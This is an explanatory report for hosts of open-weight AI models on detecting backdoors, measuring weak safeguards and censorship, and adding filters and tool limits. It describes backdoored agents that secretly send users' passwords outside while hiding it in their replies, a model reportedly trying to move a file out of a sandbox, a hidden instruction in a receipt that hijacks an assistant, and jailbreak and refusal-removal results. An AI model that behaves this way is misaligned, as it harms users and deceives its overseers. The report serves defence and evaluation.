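Comparing features requires a clean version of the same model. This suits a host checking a stranger's fine-tuned copy of Qwen against Alibaba's original. It is much less useful for checking the original, because earlier versions usually come from Alibaba too and could contain the same backdoor.

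Probes, the simple formulas that researchers have used to spot false answers about China, can also detect when a backdoor is about to act. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes on sleeper agents reached an AUROC above 99%, even when the probes' training examples didn't include the trigger. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary case. However, these sleeper agents were built for experiments, and an attacker who knew about a probe could train a backdoor to avoid it.

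A probe works only when the trigger is present, so before launch it has the same problem as any other test. It makes more sense on live traffic, because the host already calculates the activations for every request and a probe adds very little work. But with a million requests a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about 1,000 harmless requests daily.

### Comparing answers with a clean model's

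In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built agents with a more realistic backdoor. An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to run commands on a computer. These agents worked normally until the date in their instructions reached a chosen year. From then on, they still carried out the user's request but also sent the user's passwords or access keys to an outside address. They never mentioned this in their replies, so a customer who relied on the agent's summary would not have noticed.

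The researchers also trained a clean model for comparison, using the same conversations without the malicious ones. Standard tests of truthfulness, bias and safety couldn't reliably distinguish the two. On a common truthfulness test, the larger backdoored model and its clean counterpart scored within 0.3 points of each other.

Raising the temperature worked much better, because a backdoored model then sometimes shows its hidden behaviour without the trigger. At a temperature of 2.0, far above normal use, the backdoored models made the malicious call on 2–4% of ordinary requests, while the clean model never made it in 12,000 trials.

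If the true rate is 2%, a tester who sends 100 requests has a 13% chance of never seeing the malicious action (0.98¹⁰⁰), and one who sends 1,000 will almost certainly see it. Any host could afford this test. But Pallakonda and colleagues knew exactly what to search for, while a host would have to recognise an unknown malicious action among answers that high temperature has made strange in many ways.

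Backdoor training also moved the weights further than clean training did, 2.2 times as far in the smaller model and about 1.5 times as far in the larger one. To use this check, the host would need to know how the developer trained the model and repeat that training without the backdoor, which is unrealistic for a full-size model from another company.

### Checking tool calls as the model makes them

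A host can sometimes stop a backdoor without finding it. A backdoor that steals data through a tool has to make a tool call, and software can inspect that call before it runs.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested a two-stage version of this. A small classifier first rates every call. If it rates a call as dangerous, a larger language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. On 10,007 calls, the classifier alone caught every malicious one but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms to 1.73%, and the system still caught every malicious call. The average delay was 520 milliseconds per call. With a smaller model in the second stage, the system missed two malicious calls that the classifier had caught.

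All the malicious calls were the same command placed in different conversations. The perfect score therefore shows that the system reliably recognises that command, but not how well it would detect others. The agents were also small, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1.73% per call is a nuisance in long tasks. If an agent makes 50 legitimate calls and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9827⁵⁰, or about 58%. The application builder can reduce false alarms by allowing routine commands in advance. The builder usually runs the tools too, so the host may be able to inspect a call but not stop the builder's software from carrying it out. A tool-call check also doesn't detect harm in the text of the answer, such as a flaw that a backdoor puts in a program.

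### When a scan finds something

A positive result is often not a backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of detection methods on models with different kinds of planted backdoor, including one designed to escape detection. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. The search was likely to find jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that make a model drop its refusals even though nobody planted them. *ToxScreen* (2026), probably a fuller account of the same work, found that trying every token in the vocabulary could recover one-token triggers but also turned up many ordinary jailbreaks.

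As a control, the host can try the suspicious string on a clean model of about the same size. If the string works there too, it is probably a jailbreak. The host will want to fix that as well, but it isn't evidence that the developer or anyone else planted a backdoor.

Scanners can also produce false alarms. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that rated clean models "suspicious" in early tests. During development, the scanner also flagged a harmless tutorial on base64, a common way of writing data as text.

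Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the bad behaviour to a trigger based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A host may therefore have to decide what to do about a model without knowing what triggers the behaviour.

### Backdoors that no scan can feasibly find

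Better scanners can't solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that for some backdoors, no test that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish the backdoored model from one without a backdoor noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems take too long to solve.

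"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives two main constructions. One uses the same kind of digital signature that some developers put on their weights. Only an input with a valid signature triggers the backdoor, so someone without the secret key could send the model questions for years without finding an input that makes it misbehave. This works for almost any kind of model, but it assumes that the tester can only ask questions. A host also has the weights, and might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

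The other construction keeps the backdoor hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. The attacker draws the random numbers used in training from a subtly skewed distribution, and telling them apart from properly drawn ones would require solving a problem cryptographers believe is very hard. But this proof covers only some simple models, in which the random numbers stay fixed while training adjusts the rest. Training a large language model adjusts nearly all its weights over a long run, and the proof doesn't extend to that.

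So the result rules out a scanner guaranteed to catch every backdoor in every kind of model. It doesn't show that the backdoors someone might realistically plant in Qwen or Kimi are undetectable, and Microsoft's scanner found most of those it was tested on. The result also applies only to detection before use. Even a perfectly hidden backdoor has to do something harmful eventually, and a check on tool calls could catch it then.

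### The record of known cases

In August 2026, Viola Zhou reported in the technology publication Rest of World that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026). US officials still cite backdoors as a reason to restrict these models.

The lack of known cases is some evidence that these models have no backdoors, but it is weaker than it sounds. So many people use the models that somebody would probably have noticed a backdoor that fired often. But one triggered only by a particular company's name or a date in 2028 could easily have gone unnoticed. Methods for finding such triggers are new, and researchers have mostly tried them on small models.

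The developers also have a strong reason not to plant a backdoor. A company can't recall weights it has published, so the evidence would stay on thousands of machines, where better scanners could find it later. Discovery could ruin its business abroad. This argument is weaker for a stranger who re-uploads a model under a throwaway account.

Backdoors can be planted even in very large models. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle in which contestants had to find backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters. According to a contestant, zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the organisers apparently used 20,000 hours of chip time to plant them. The contestants had the complete weights and knew that the backdoors existed, yet trying lots of prompts didn't work well for zxsimon's team. DeepSeek had nothing to do with these backdoors,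 which show that an outsider can plant them in a copy of its model.

A more recent claim concerns a model as its developer released it. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* (2026) reported that Cohere, a rival AI company, had seen Qwen3.8-Flash-Next try to send a test file from a sandbox, a closed testing environment, to a server in Beijing.

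If the account is right, any host should want to know about the attempted transfer, but it isn't necessarily a backdoor. A model trained on a lot of sample code for Alibaba's cloud services might fill in one of their addresses because such addresses were common in that code, much as an American model might fill in an Amazon one. To tell the difference, a host could run the same kind of repeated, matched tests as for insecure code, with models from other countries for comparison. Cohere competes with Alibaba, so someone else should repeat the test, but hosts shouldn't ignore the result for that reason.

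### What a clean scan is worth

How much a clean scan should reassure a host depends on how likely a backdoor was in the first place and how many backdoors the scan would catch. Let p be the probability of a backdoor before the scan, called the prior. Let d be the share of backdoors that the scan catches and f its false alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a backdoor after a clean result is

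p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If 100 of 10,000 models (1%) have a backdoor, a scan that catches 85% of backdoors and raises no false alarms finds 85 and misses 15. It also passes the 9,900 clean models, so 15 of the 9,915 models that pass have a backdoor. Passing the scan therefore lowers the probability that a model has a backdoor from 1% to about 0.15%. If the scan catches only 20% of backdoors, it misses 80, so 80 of the 9,980 models that pass have a backdoor. Passing then barely lowers the probability, from 1% to about 0.8%.

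| Prior | After a clean scan that catches 85% | After a clean scan that catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.015% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 0.15% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 8.2% |

d should be an average over all the backdoors that someone might actually have planted. The 85% from Microsoft's results is roughly right for fixed phrases in small models, but it doesn't justify using the middle column. If only a fifth of the possible backdoors use a fixed phrase and the scanner misses all the rest, d is 0.2 × 0.85, or 17%. An attacker who tried the published scanner before releasing the model would lower d further. For a large model from a capable developer, the right-hand column is probably closer to the truth.

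A second scan helps most if it looks for something different. Two scans that each catch 85% of backdoors and fail independently would together miss about 2%, so two clean results would lower a 1% prior probability of a backdoor to about 0.02%. If both scans miss the same backdoors, the second adds nothing. Microsoft's scanner looks for memorised phrases and activation-matched fine-tuning looks for unusual topics, so they make a sensible pair.

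False alarms barely affect the value of a clean result, but they make a positive result much less reliable. With a 5% false alarm rate, the scan that catches 85% of backdoored models would flag 85 of them and 495 clean ones, so a flagged model would have only about a 15% chance of containing a backdoor. That justifies examining the model more closely, but not accusing its developer.

The prior probability that a model has a backdoor is the hardest number to defend. The lack of known cases isn't enough to determine it. Suppose people have used and studied 100 major releases without finding a backdoor. The true rate is probably below about 3% if they would have found every backdoor, but it could be as high as 15% if they would have found only one in five.

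A host also has to consider who could have altered the model and why. Fedasiuk points out that Chinese developers come under the National Intelligence Law and may have to "support, assist, and cooperate" with state intelligence work. That is a reason to set the prior probability of a backdoor above zero, though it doesn't show that anyone has asked for one. The prior should be lower for files that match the developer's signed originals than for files converted by a stranger. It should be higher if the host's customers include defence contractors or dissidents, because an attacker would have more reason to target them.

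The 1% prior is therefore a judgement rather than a measurement, so a host should repeat the calculation with priors of 10% and 0.1%. If either result would change the host's decision, the scan is inconclusive. The host should record the scanner's version, the exact weights scanned and the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find. A host can accurately describe a clean result from Microsoft's scanner as "no fixed-phrase backdoor found", but not as "free of backdoors".

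## Measuring weak safeguards and adding protection at the host

A model with no backdoor can still be risky to serve if it helps criminals or follows instructions from strangers. These weaknesses are easier to deal with than a backdoor, because a host can measure them fairly directly and add its own protection. Refusals learned in training are model-level safeguards. The filters, classifiers and monitors that a company runs around the model are system-level safeguards, which don't come with the downloaded model.

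### Harmful requests, jailbreaks and hijacking

The simplest failure is when a model complies with a plainly harmful request, such as writing a program that locks a hospital's files for ransom.

A model can refuse every plain request and still comply with a jailbreak, such as the same request presented as part of a story, so a host has to test both.

In agent hijacking, as CAISI describes it, an attacker puts instructions into material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from the user's task. The user doesn't have to be malicious. Suppose the holiday-rental assistant can open attachments and send email, and someone uploads a receipt that includes, in tiny print, an instruction to send other guests' addresses to an outside account. If the assistant follows the instruction, the victims are the rental company and its guests, whereas the ransomware program mostly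 hurts people who have never used the service.

### CAISI's results for DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

CAISI's 2025 evaluation found DeepSeek's models much less secure than the American models it tested. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. CAISI's summary doesn't give the rates behind the 12-fold figure, which could mean 1% against 12% or 5% against 60%.

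The July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is much more mixed.

| What CAISI tested | GLM-5.2's result |
|---|---|
| 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose | Refused most |
| The same requests with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Still refused most |
| 10 tasks in building a working attack from a known software flaw | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered fewer than other Chinese models, many more than American ones |
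| Hijacking with the best of 31 public attacks | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with attacks tailored to the model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, less long than closed American ones |

The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so a user who got past a refusal might not have gained much.

In tests on cyberattacks, GLM-5.2 refused to help people who announced a malicious purpose, but it worked through all ten exploit tasks, each of which could run to 300 messages. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program.) CAISI attributes this to safeguards that don't fully prevent such help when the request doesn't sound overtly malicious. This is a serious weakness because a competent attacker has no reason to announce a crime. A host that tested GLM-5.2 only with openly criminal requests would have rated its safeguards highly and missed the help that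 is more useful to attackers.

Two of the better results need some caution. One is based on only thirty requests, so if a model complied with three of them, its true compliance rate on similar requests could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. The other is a clean record against published attacks, which is weaker evidence than it sounds because developers can train against those attacks. The tailored attacks are a harder test, but CAISI ran them on only one malicious task, delivered in one way.

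### Why the comparison with American models is uneven

CAISI tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards on, including any special classifiers the developer had set up. It tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 as bare weights. So an American model's refusal to answer a biology question could have come from its training or from a filter around it.

The set-up is reasonable for comparing what a customer gets from each product before adding anything, but it can't show whether American developers train their models to refuse better than Chinese developers do. To find that out, CAISI would also have to test the American models with their filters off, and ideally the Chinese ones behind a filter of similar quality. The gap in the biology results therefore combines the effects of refusal training and filtering, and a host can add a filter of its own.

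Readers also have to check which part of a CAISI report a figure comes from, because the American models' system-level safeguards were not on in every test. When CAISI tested raw ability, it turned off these safeguards for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview to measure what the models could do without them.

### Each version needs its own test

Country of origin is a poor guide to these weaknesses. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 appeared more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models, and the same model did very well on one measure and very badly on another. Origin is still a weak clue, since every Chinese model tested answered more of the biology questions than the American ones did, but the uneven set-up could account for some of that. Weak safeguards are also common among open-weight models. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand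 Prompts*, tested eight such models for the network company Cisco and found weaknesses in all of them.

The developer's name isn't a much better guide. According to Z.ai's model page for *GLM-5.3*, released in August 2026, the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and further training alone more than doubled its scores on exploitation benchmarks. The company found that this ability "developed faster than we expected". Japan's AI Safety Institute also measured more than a doubling, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). A host that replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 but kept the old test results would have greatly understated the new model's danger.

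Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the layers of protection as systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, but only the training carries over to downloaded weights.

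The training doesn't seem to hold up well. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked against safeguarded Claude models. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, and their comparison is uneven in the same way as CAISI's. It is unclear whether GLM-5.3 refuses less reliably than GLM-5.2 or whether Anthropic's techniques were simply better than the public jailbreaks CAISI used. Even so, a 64% bypass rate is far too high for a host to rely on the model's own refusals.

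There is less evidence on Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, shortly before the planned release of the weights. Kimi's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated company network. In one of ten attempts, it completed all 32 steps of the network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, though nobody was defending the network. The institutes don't say whether Moonshot's own filters were running, so a host can't tell whether the failure came from the weights alone. They also didn't report results for jailbreaks or hijacking.

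A host can't just wait for official results. CAISI's (2026) separate report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost but not safeguards. Weak refusals are also becoming more dangerous. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025.

### Filters on requests and answers

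An input classifier is usually a small model that reads each request and estimates how likely it is to fall into a forbidden category, such as malware. The host picks a threshold and blocks any request that scores above it. An output classifier does the same with each answer, so it can catch harmful answers to innocent-looking requests.

Running a classifier takes only modest extra computing. A classifier with 4 billion parameters, reading the same text as a model that uses 40 billion for each word, adds very roughly a tenth to the work. Output classifiers can also delay the answer. The host either holds the answer back until the classifier has read it, or shows it word by word and risks cutting it off after the harmful part has appeared.

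The larger cost is false alarms. Suppose a host handles a million requests a day and 100 of them are malicious. Its classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

100 × 0.9 = 90 malicious requests flagged

999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 harmless requests flagged

Fewer than 2% of the flagged requests are malicious, so blocking them all would turn away 5,000 harmless requests to stop 90 malicious ones. A second stage helps, as it did with tool calls. A larger model rereads only the requests the classifier flagged. If it clears 95% of the harmless requests and keeps 95% of the malicious ones flagged, about 250 harmless and 85 malicious requests remain flagged. The host then misses four or five more attacks but blocks about 4,750 fewer harmless requests. These rates are invented, and a host should measure its own.

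False alarms will fall more heavily on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. A nurse asking about overdoses uses many of the same words as a poisoner, and a security engineer testing their company's software asks for the same code as an attacker. A filter that blocked all exploit work would hinder people trying to fix software flaws. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes a public ledger in which Z.ai lists 2,436 such flaws identified in 269 open-source projects.

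Classifiers also miss things, especially in languages that were rare in their training data and in long tasks where no single message looks bad. A filter that judged each message separately might well have approved all 300 steps of an exploit task. The filter should therefore check the recent conversation as well as the newest message, though this takes more compute.

### Tools, accounts and logs

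Filters are a weaker defence against hijacking, because an instruction such as "forward the invoice to this address" is ordinary in most emails. According to a policy draft by ekr (2026), nobody yet knows how to eliminate the risk that someone who can feed text to a model will make it misbehave. It is safer to assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed, and to limit what the agent can then do.

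The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) puts it first among ten principles for managing agents. The rental assistant could open only the current guest's booking and send email only to the address on that booking. The instruction in the fake receipt would then fail even if the model tried to follow it.

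These limits belong in the software that runs the tools, because the model may not follow limits that are written only in the system prompt. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in its tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Tool limits make an application less convenient and take engineering time to build. Asking a person to confirm every payment stops being safe once that person starts clicking "yes" without reading. The limits can also block a legitimate change to another guest's booking or allow a refund that an attacker has asked for. Where the application builder runs the tools, the host can only recommend limits and provide sensible defaults.

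Account checks suit abilities that are valuable to some customers but dangerous in general. Baptista and Chen report that Anthropic offers Mythos, a version of its model without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to vetted organisations. Z.ai keeps some sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners. A host could block exploit work by default and allow it for companies that prove who they are. Checking takes staff time, drives away some customers, and tends to shut out students and independent researchers who have no company to vouch for them.

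Determined people get round these checks. The House Homeland Security Committee cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models on a large scale. If that happened to the best-funded companies, a small host shouldn't expect a credit card check to offer much protection. A gateway makes the problem worse, because thousands of users may look like one large customer to the host. The gateway can help by passing on a stable code for each user without revealing the user's name.

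Logging lets a host find out afterwards what happened. Storage is cheap, since a million requests a day at 10 kilobytes each take up 10 gigabytes. Privacy is the bigger problem, because the log may hold medical questions and business secrets, and a thief who steals it gets everything at once. As a compromise, a host can keep flagged conversations for some months and delete the rest within days, though it will then lose any unflagged early stages of a slow attack.

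Abuse monitoring means looking for patterns across an account's requests, such as hundreds of attempts to rephrase the same refused question, and having people review the flagged requests. In the example above, reviewing 335 flagged requests a day at three minutes each would take nearly 17 hours, which is full-time work for at least two people. Reviewers usually see the requests only after the harm has happened, and a legitimate security tester's traffic can look much like an attacker's.

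### Testing the whole service again

A host that has added protection needs to test the complete service, because it can't tell from separate scores for the model and the filter how many harmful answers will get through. Suppose the bare model answers 40 of 100 harmful requests, and the filter, tested alone, misses 10 of the 100. If the filter's misses are unrelated to which requests the model answers, about 4 harmful answers get through. If the model answers every request the filter misses, all 10 get through.

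The host should run the same requests on the bare model and on the full service, including a large set of harmless requests from fields such as medicine and security. Without the harmless requests, a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score. To test for hijacking, the host needs to use realistic tools and documents and list the results for each malicious task separately. Otherwise, an agent that never leaks a password but often sends phishing emails could get a reassuring average score.

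CAISI also recommends repeated attempts and attacks that adapt to the system. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 independent attempts (1 − 0.95²⁵). The tester can adapt attacks as the cloud company Ubicloud did when it compared leading open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.8. After the standard benchmarks, Ubicloud had an AI agent read the scores, start with each model's weakest results and search for new failures. Opus 4.8 helped to run and write up the study, which is a possible source of bias because it was also the baseline.

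The host should repeat a short version of these tests whenever it changes the model, its precision, the filter or the available tools, and run the full version for every new model release.

### What a host's filter can't do once the weights are public

Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the host's filters and can cheaply remove the model's refusals too. The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report puts the cost of removing them from GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing power, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts it at about $1,200. Either sum is trivial to an organised criminal group. CAISI warns that people can circumvent any safeguards on a self-hosted open-weight model, however robust. Because it didn't test any altered copies, its results show how easily someone can misuse the model by prompting alone, which sets a lower limit on what an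 attacker can do.

So blocking malware requests does little to stop a skilled attacker, who can rent a machine and run a copy of the model with its safeguards removed. The filter does stop people without the skill or patience to do that, and it keeps the host from supplying the help itself. How much the filter matters depends on how attackers get their models, and the evidence on that is poor. The House committees point to break-ins at several South Korean banks in autumn 2026, in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Account checks and monitoring might have caught the attack if the attacker used a commercial host, but no host could have done anything if the model ran on the attacker's own machine.

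Protection against hijacking doesn't have this weakness. An attacker who wants the rental company's guest list has to get instructions into the company's assistant, because a stripped copy of the model on another machine has no access to that data. The copy may help the attacker rehearse, but the tool limits will still apply to an attack on the real service.

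## Deciding whether to serve, change, label or refuse a model

A host that has finished its tests can serve the model as it is, retrain it, serve it with a warning, or refuse to carry it. Several large companies have already made this choice about Chinese models. Their public pages describe malware scanning fairly concretely but are much vaguer about how the models behave.

### What hosts tell their customers

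Microsoft scans the files of its "highest-visibility" models for malware, known vulnerabilities, tampering and backdoors before launch. Its examples of backdoors are files that run unauthorised code or contact outside networks. When it released its trigger scanner, Microsoft described the scanning on Foundry, its model platform, as a defence against malware, and treated behaviour hidden in the weights as a separate problem. A customer who sees "backdoor detection" could easily conclude that Microsoft has searched for sleeper agents, but Microsoft's description of the scanning doesn't support that conclusion.

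Microsoft also tests behaviour. It said DeepSeek-R1 had undergone "rigorous red teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) "and safety evaluations" (Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*). It later announced that R1-0528 had undergone its safety evaluations too. In CAISI's tests, R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak. CAISI didn't test it behind Microsoft's filters, but the example shows why customers need to know an evaluation's results, not just that it took place.

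The warning in Microsoft's *DeepSeek V3.2* is more useful. Microsoft tells customers that it and outside researchers found the model "less aligned than other models", with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, added the same model and five other Chinese ones in February 2026, promising "frontier-class performance at significantly lower inference costs" in *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). In a blog post on DeepSeek, AWS tells customers to check the output for bias and monitor the results themselves. The same post recommends the model to global businesses partly for its "cultural sensitivity", although DeepSeek refused many Chinese political questions in Pan and Xu's study.

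Microsoft sells Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 directly, and says in its *Model catalog overview* that such models have "undergone rigorous evaluation". Its page for Kimi K2.6 lists 33 benchmarks, but the "Safety evaluations" and "Known limitations" sections contain only a note that Moonshot hasn't supplied the information. Microsoft warns that the model is more likely than usual to trip its filter for protected material, turns on other filters by default, and advises customers to do their own testing. The page doesn't mention political censorship, so customers can't tell from it whether Microsoft tested for it.

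Smaller hosts often reuse the developer's description of a model. FriendliAI, a specialist host, offers a version of DeepSeek-R1 that Microsoft retrained, and describes it in almost exactly Microsoft's words. In its catalogue, NVIDIA adds a notice that it neither owns nor developed the Kimi model it offers. On Hugging Face, a model repository, the model's publisher uploads the description, so readers see the publisher's account of its own tests.

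A customer who uses a gateway may not know which host's terms apply. Vercel's *DeepSeek models now available via Azure on AI Gateway* explains that if one host fails, the gateway tries the next on its list, with no code changes by the customer. That keeps a product running, but the second host may lack the filters that led the customer to choose the first.

### Training the censorship out

In February 2025, Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1. eWeek quotes the company as saying it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". According to the entry *R1 1776* in the software directory There's AI For That, Perplexity identified about 300 topics that China censors and collected about 40,000 user prompts on them in several languages. It then trained DeepSeek-R1 on answers that included the reasoning behind them.

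Perplexity wrote more than 1,000 test questions and had people and language models judge whether the new model evaded them or gave sanitised answers. Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports that the model stayed fully uncensored and that its mathematics and reasoning were on a par with the original's. Neither claim has held up completely. Rager and colleagues found refusals in the 8-bit copy of a smaller model that Perplexity had retrained in the same way, and Microsoft found that R1 1776 had become significantly worse at mathematics problems in Chinese.

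Microsoft had a reason to look for bias in DeepSeek-R1, since it was releasing a rival. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* (2025) describes a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 350,000 multilingual examples covering topics with reported biases, plus 110,000 examples meant to teach it to refuse harmful requests. Microsoft used DeepSeek-R1 itself to generate the reasoning and answers for both sets. A censored model can be used for this because such models often still contain the suppressed facts and will output them when prompted in the right way.

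Microsoft tested MAI-DS-R1 on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages about topics that R1 blocked. The model answered 99.3% of them, the same share as R1 1776, and its answers were more relevant. (Microsoft wrote that the model was "blocking" 99.3%, evidently by mistake.) Its general reasoning matched R1's, and it produced less harmful content than R1 or R1 1776 on 320 test requests.

The remaining 0.7% is about 23 prompts, which would hardly matter if they were spread evenly across languages. But if each language had 300 prompts and all 23 were in one language, the model would still block nearly 8% of the questions in that language. A bigger gap in the evidence is that a relevant answer repeating Beijing's position could pass both of Microsoft's tests, which measured whether the model answered and whether the answer was relevant. Microsoft warns that the model may retain biases from DeepSeek-R1.

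The extra safety examples help prevent a model from losing its useful refusals along with the political ones. Quicker ways to make a model stop refusing, such as suppressing the activation pattern that accompanies refusal, can remove both. One user who had tried models altered like this reported that they went from saying nothing bad about China to joking about its leader, and also began helping with cybersecurity tasks they had refused before. A host that retrains a model to talk about Tiananmen should therefore repeat its malware and jailbreak tests.

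Some methods need no retraining. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge* (2026), a forum post on Casademunt and colleagues' research, describes two that worked well on heavily censored models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax. The researchers either gave the model plain text to continue, without the usual chat markers, or first showed it other questions with truthful answers. A host could build the second method into a system prompt fairly easily, but this would make every request longer, and the tendency to censor would remain in the weights whenever a customer replaced the prompt.

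### What CTGT's experiment adds

CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on finance answers written by DeepSeek V4 Flash to find out whether it would also pick up DeepSeek's censorship. This is distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the output of a "teacher" model. Albergotti reported in July 2026 that the research showed that censorship in Chinese models "can be undone", but CTGT didn't retrain a Chinese model.

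CTGT's founder gives the details in a forum post (cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*). The company wrote 152 matched pairs of prompts, such as a prompt about the famine of China's Great Leap Forward paired with one about the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four American language models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated closely with 96 human scores (0.948). On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's average score differed by about 45 points between the Chinese and non-Chinese versions. Every student model stayed within one point of the model it started from.

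It is a bit unfair of one critic to call this self-evident because the training data contained nothing sensitive about China. In earlier experiments on "subliminal learning", a student model picked up its teacher's preference for owls from lists of numbers alone. The effect appeared when the two models came from the same family, which DeepSeek and gpt-oss do not. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) also reports robust transfer. The researchers altered a Llama and a Qwen model to behave worse, trained students only on those models' harmless answers, and tested the students with 100 jailbreak prompts.

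So CTGT's result is reassuring for a company that wants to teach an American model a narrow skill using DeepSeek's answers. It provides little evidence about broad training data, or about a Chinese teacher paired with a student built on a Chinese model such as Qwen, a pairing CTGT plans to test next. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-70B by training a Meta Llama model on R1's answers, and Rager and colleagues found a long list of forbidden topics in it, so an American base does not protect a model when the training data is broad enough.

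The experiment also doesn't show how learning from DeepSeek affected the student's other abilities. CTGT's best finance score, 83.6%, came from a version that used gpt-oss-120B as its own teacher. CTGT sells distilled models to companies in regulated industries, which its founder describes as hesitant about Chinese models, so it has an interest in reassuring them. But it has published its prompts and code, which makes the result easy to check.

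### Whether the editor's slant replaces the developer's

Perplexity describes R1 1776 as providing "unbiased, accurate, and factual information", but Perplexity itself chose the 300 topics and decided which answers were good enough to train on. China censors all of these topics, so the training does not correct any bias the model has on other subjects, such as American drone strikes. The training could also add bias if the answers consistently sided with the US government.

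Using American models to write or grade the answers doesn't settle the matter either, because they could err in either direction. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus leaned further towards Beijing's positions when researchers questioned them in Chinese. An editor who relied on them for the Chinese training answers might restore some of the slant the editing was meant to remove.

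How far an edit replaces one slant with another depends on what the editor teaches the model. Training a model to report that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 corrects an omission, and the evidence for the killings doesn't depend on the editor's politics. Training it to favour or oppose Taiwanese independence swaps one opinion for another. An editor can avoid most such swaps by training on documented facts and teaching the model to attribute disputed claims to the people who make them.

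A host can also test for new slant by asking the model the same matched questions about China, the United States and some other countries before and after retraining. If the model's answers are franker about Beijing and just as frank as before about Washington, the retraining has probably worked. If the model now criticises Washington less readily, the retraining has introduced a new bias. Neither Perplexity's nor Microsoft's model card describes a test like this. Even so, a retrained model that answers with some slant is usually better for the user than one that refuses, because the user can at least compare its answer with other sources.

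### Matching the response to the use

For a maths tool, the host should usually serve the model unchanged. Students will rarely run into its political refusals, and retraining could damage the ability the customer is paying for, as it seems to have done to R1 1776's mathematics in Chinese. The host should still publish the censorship result, since the builder might later add a history course.

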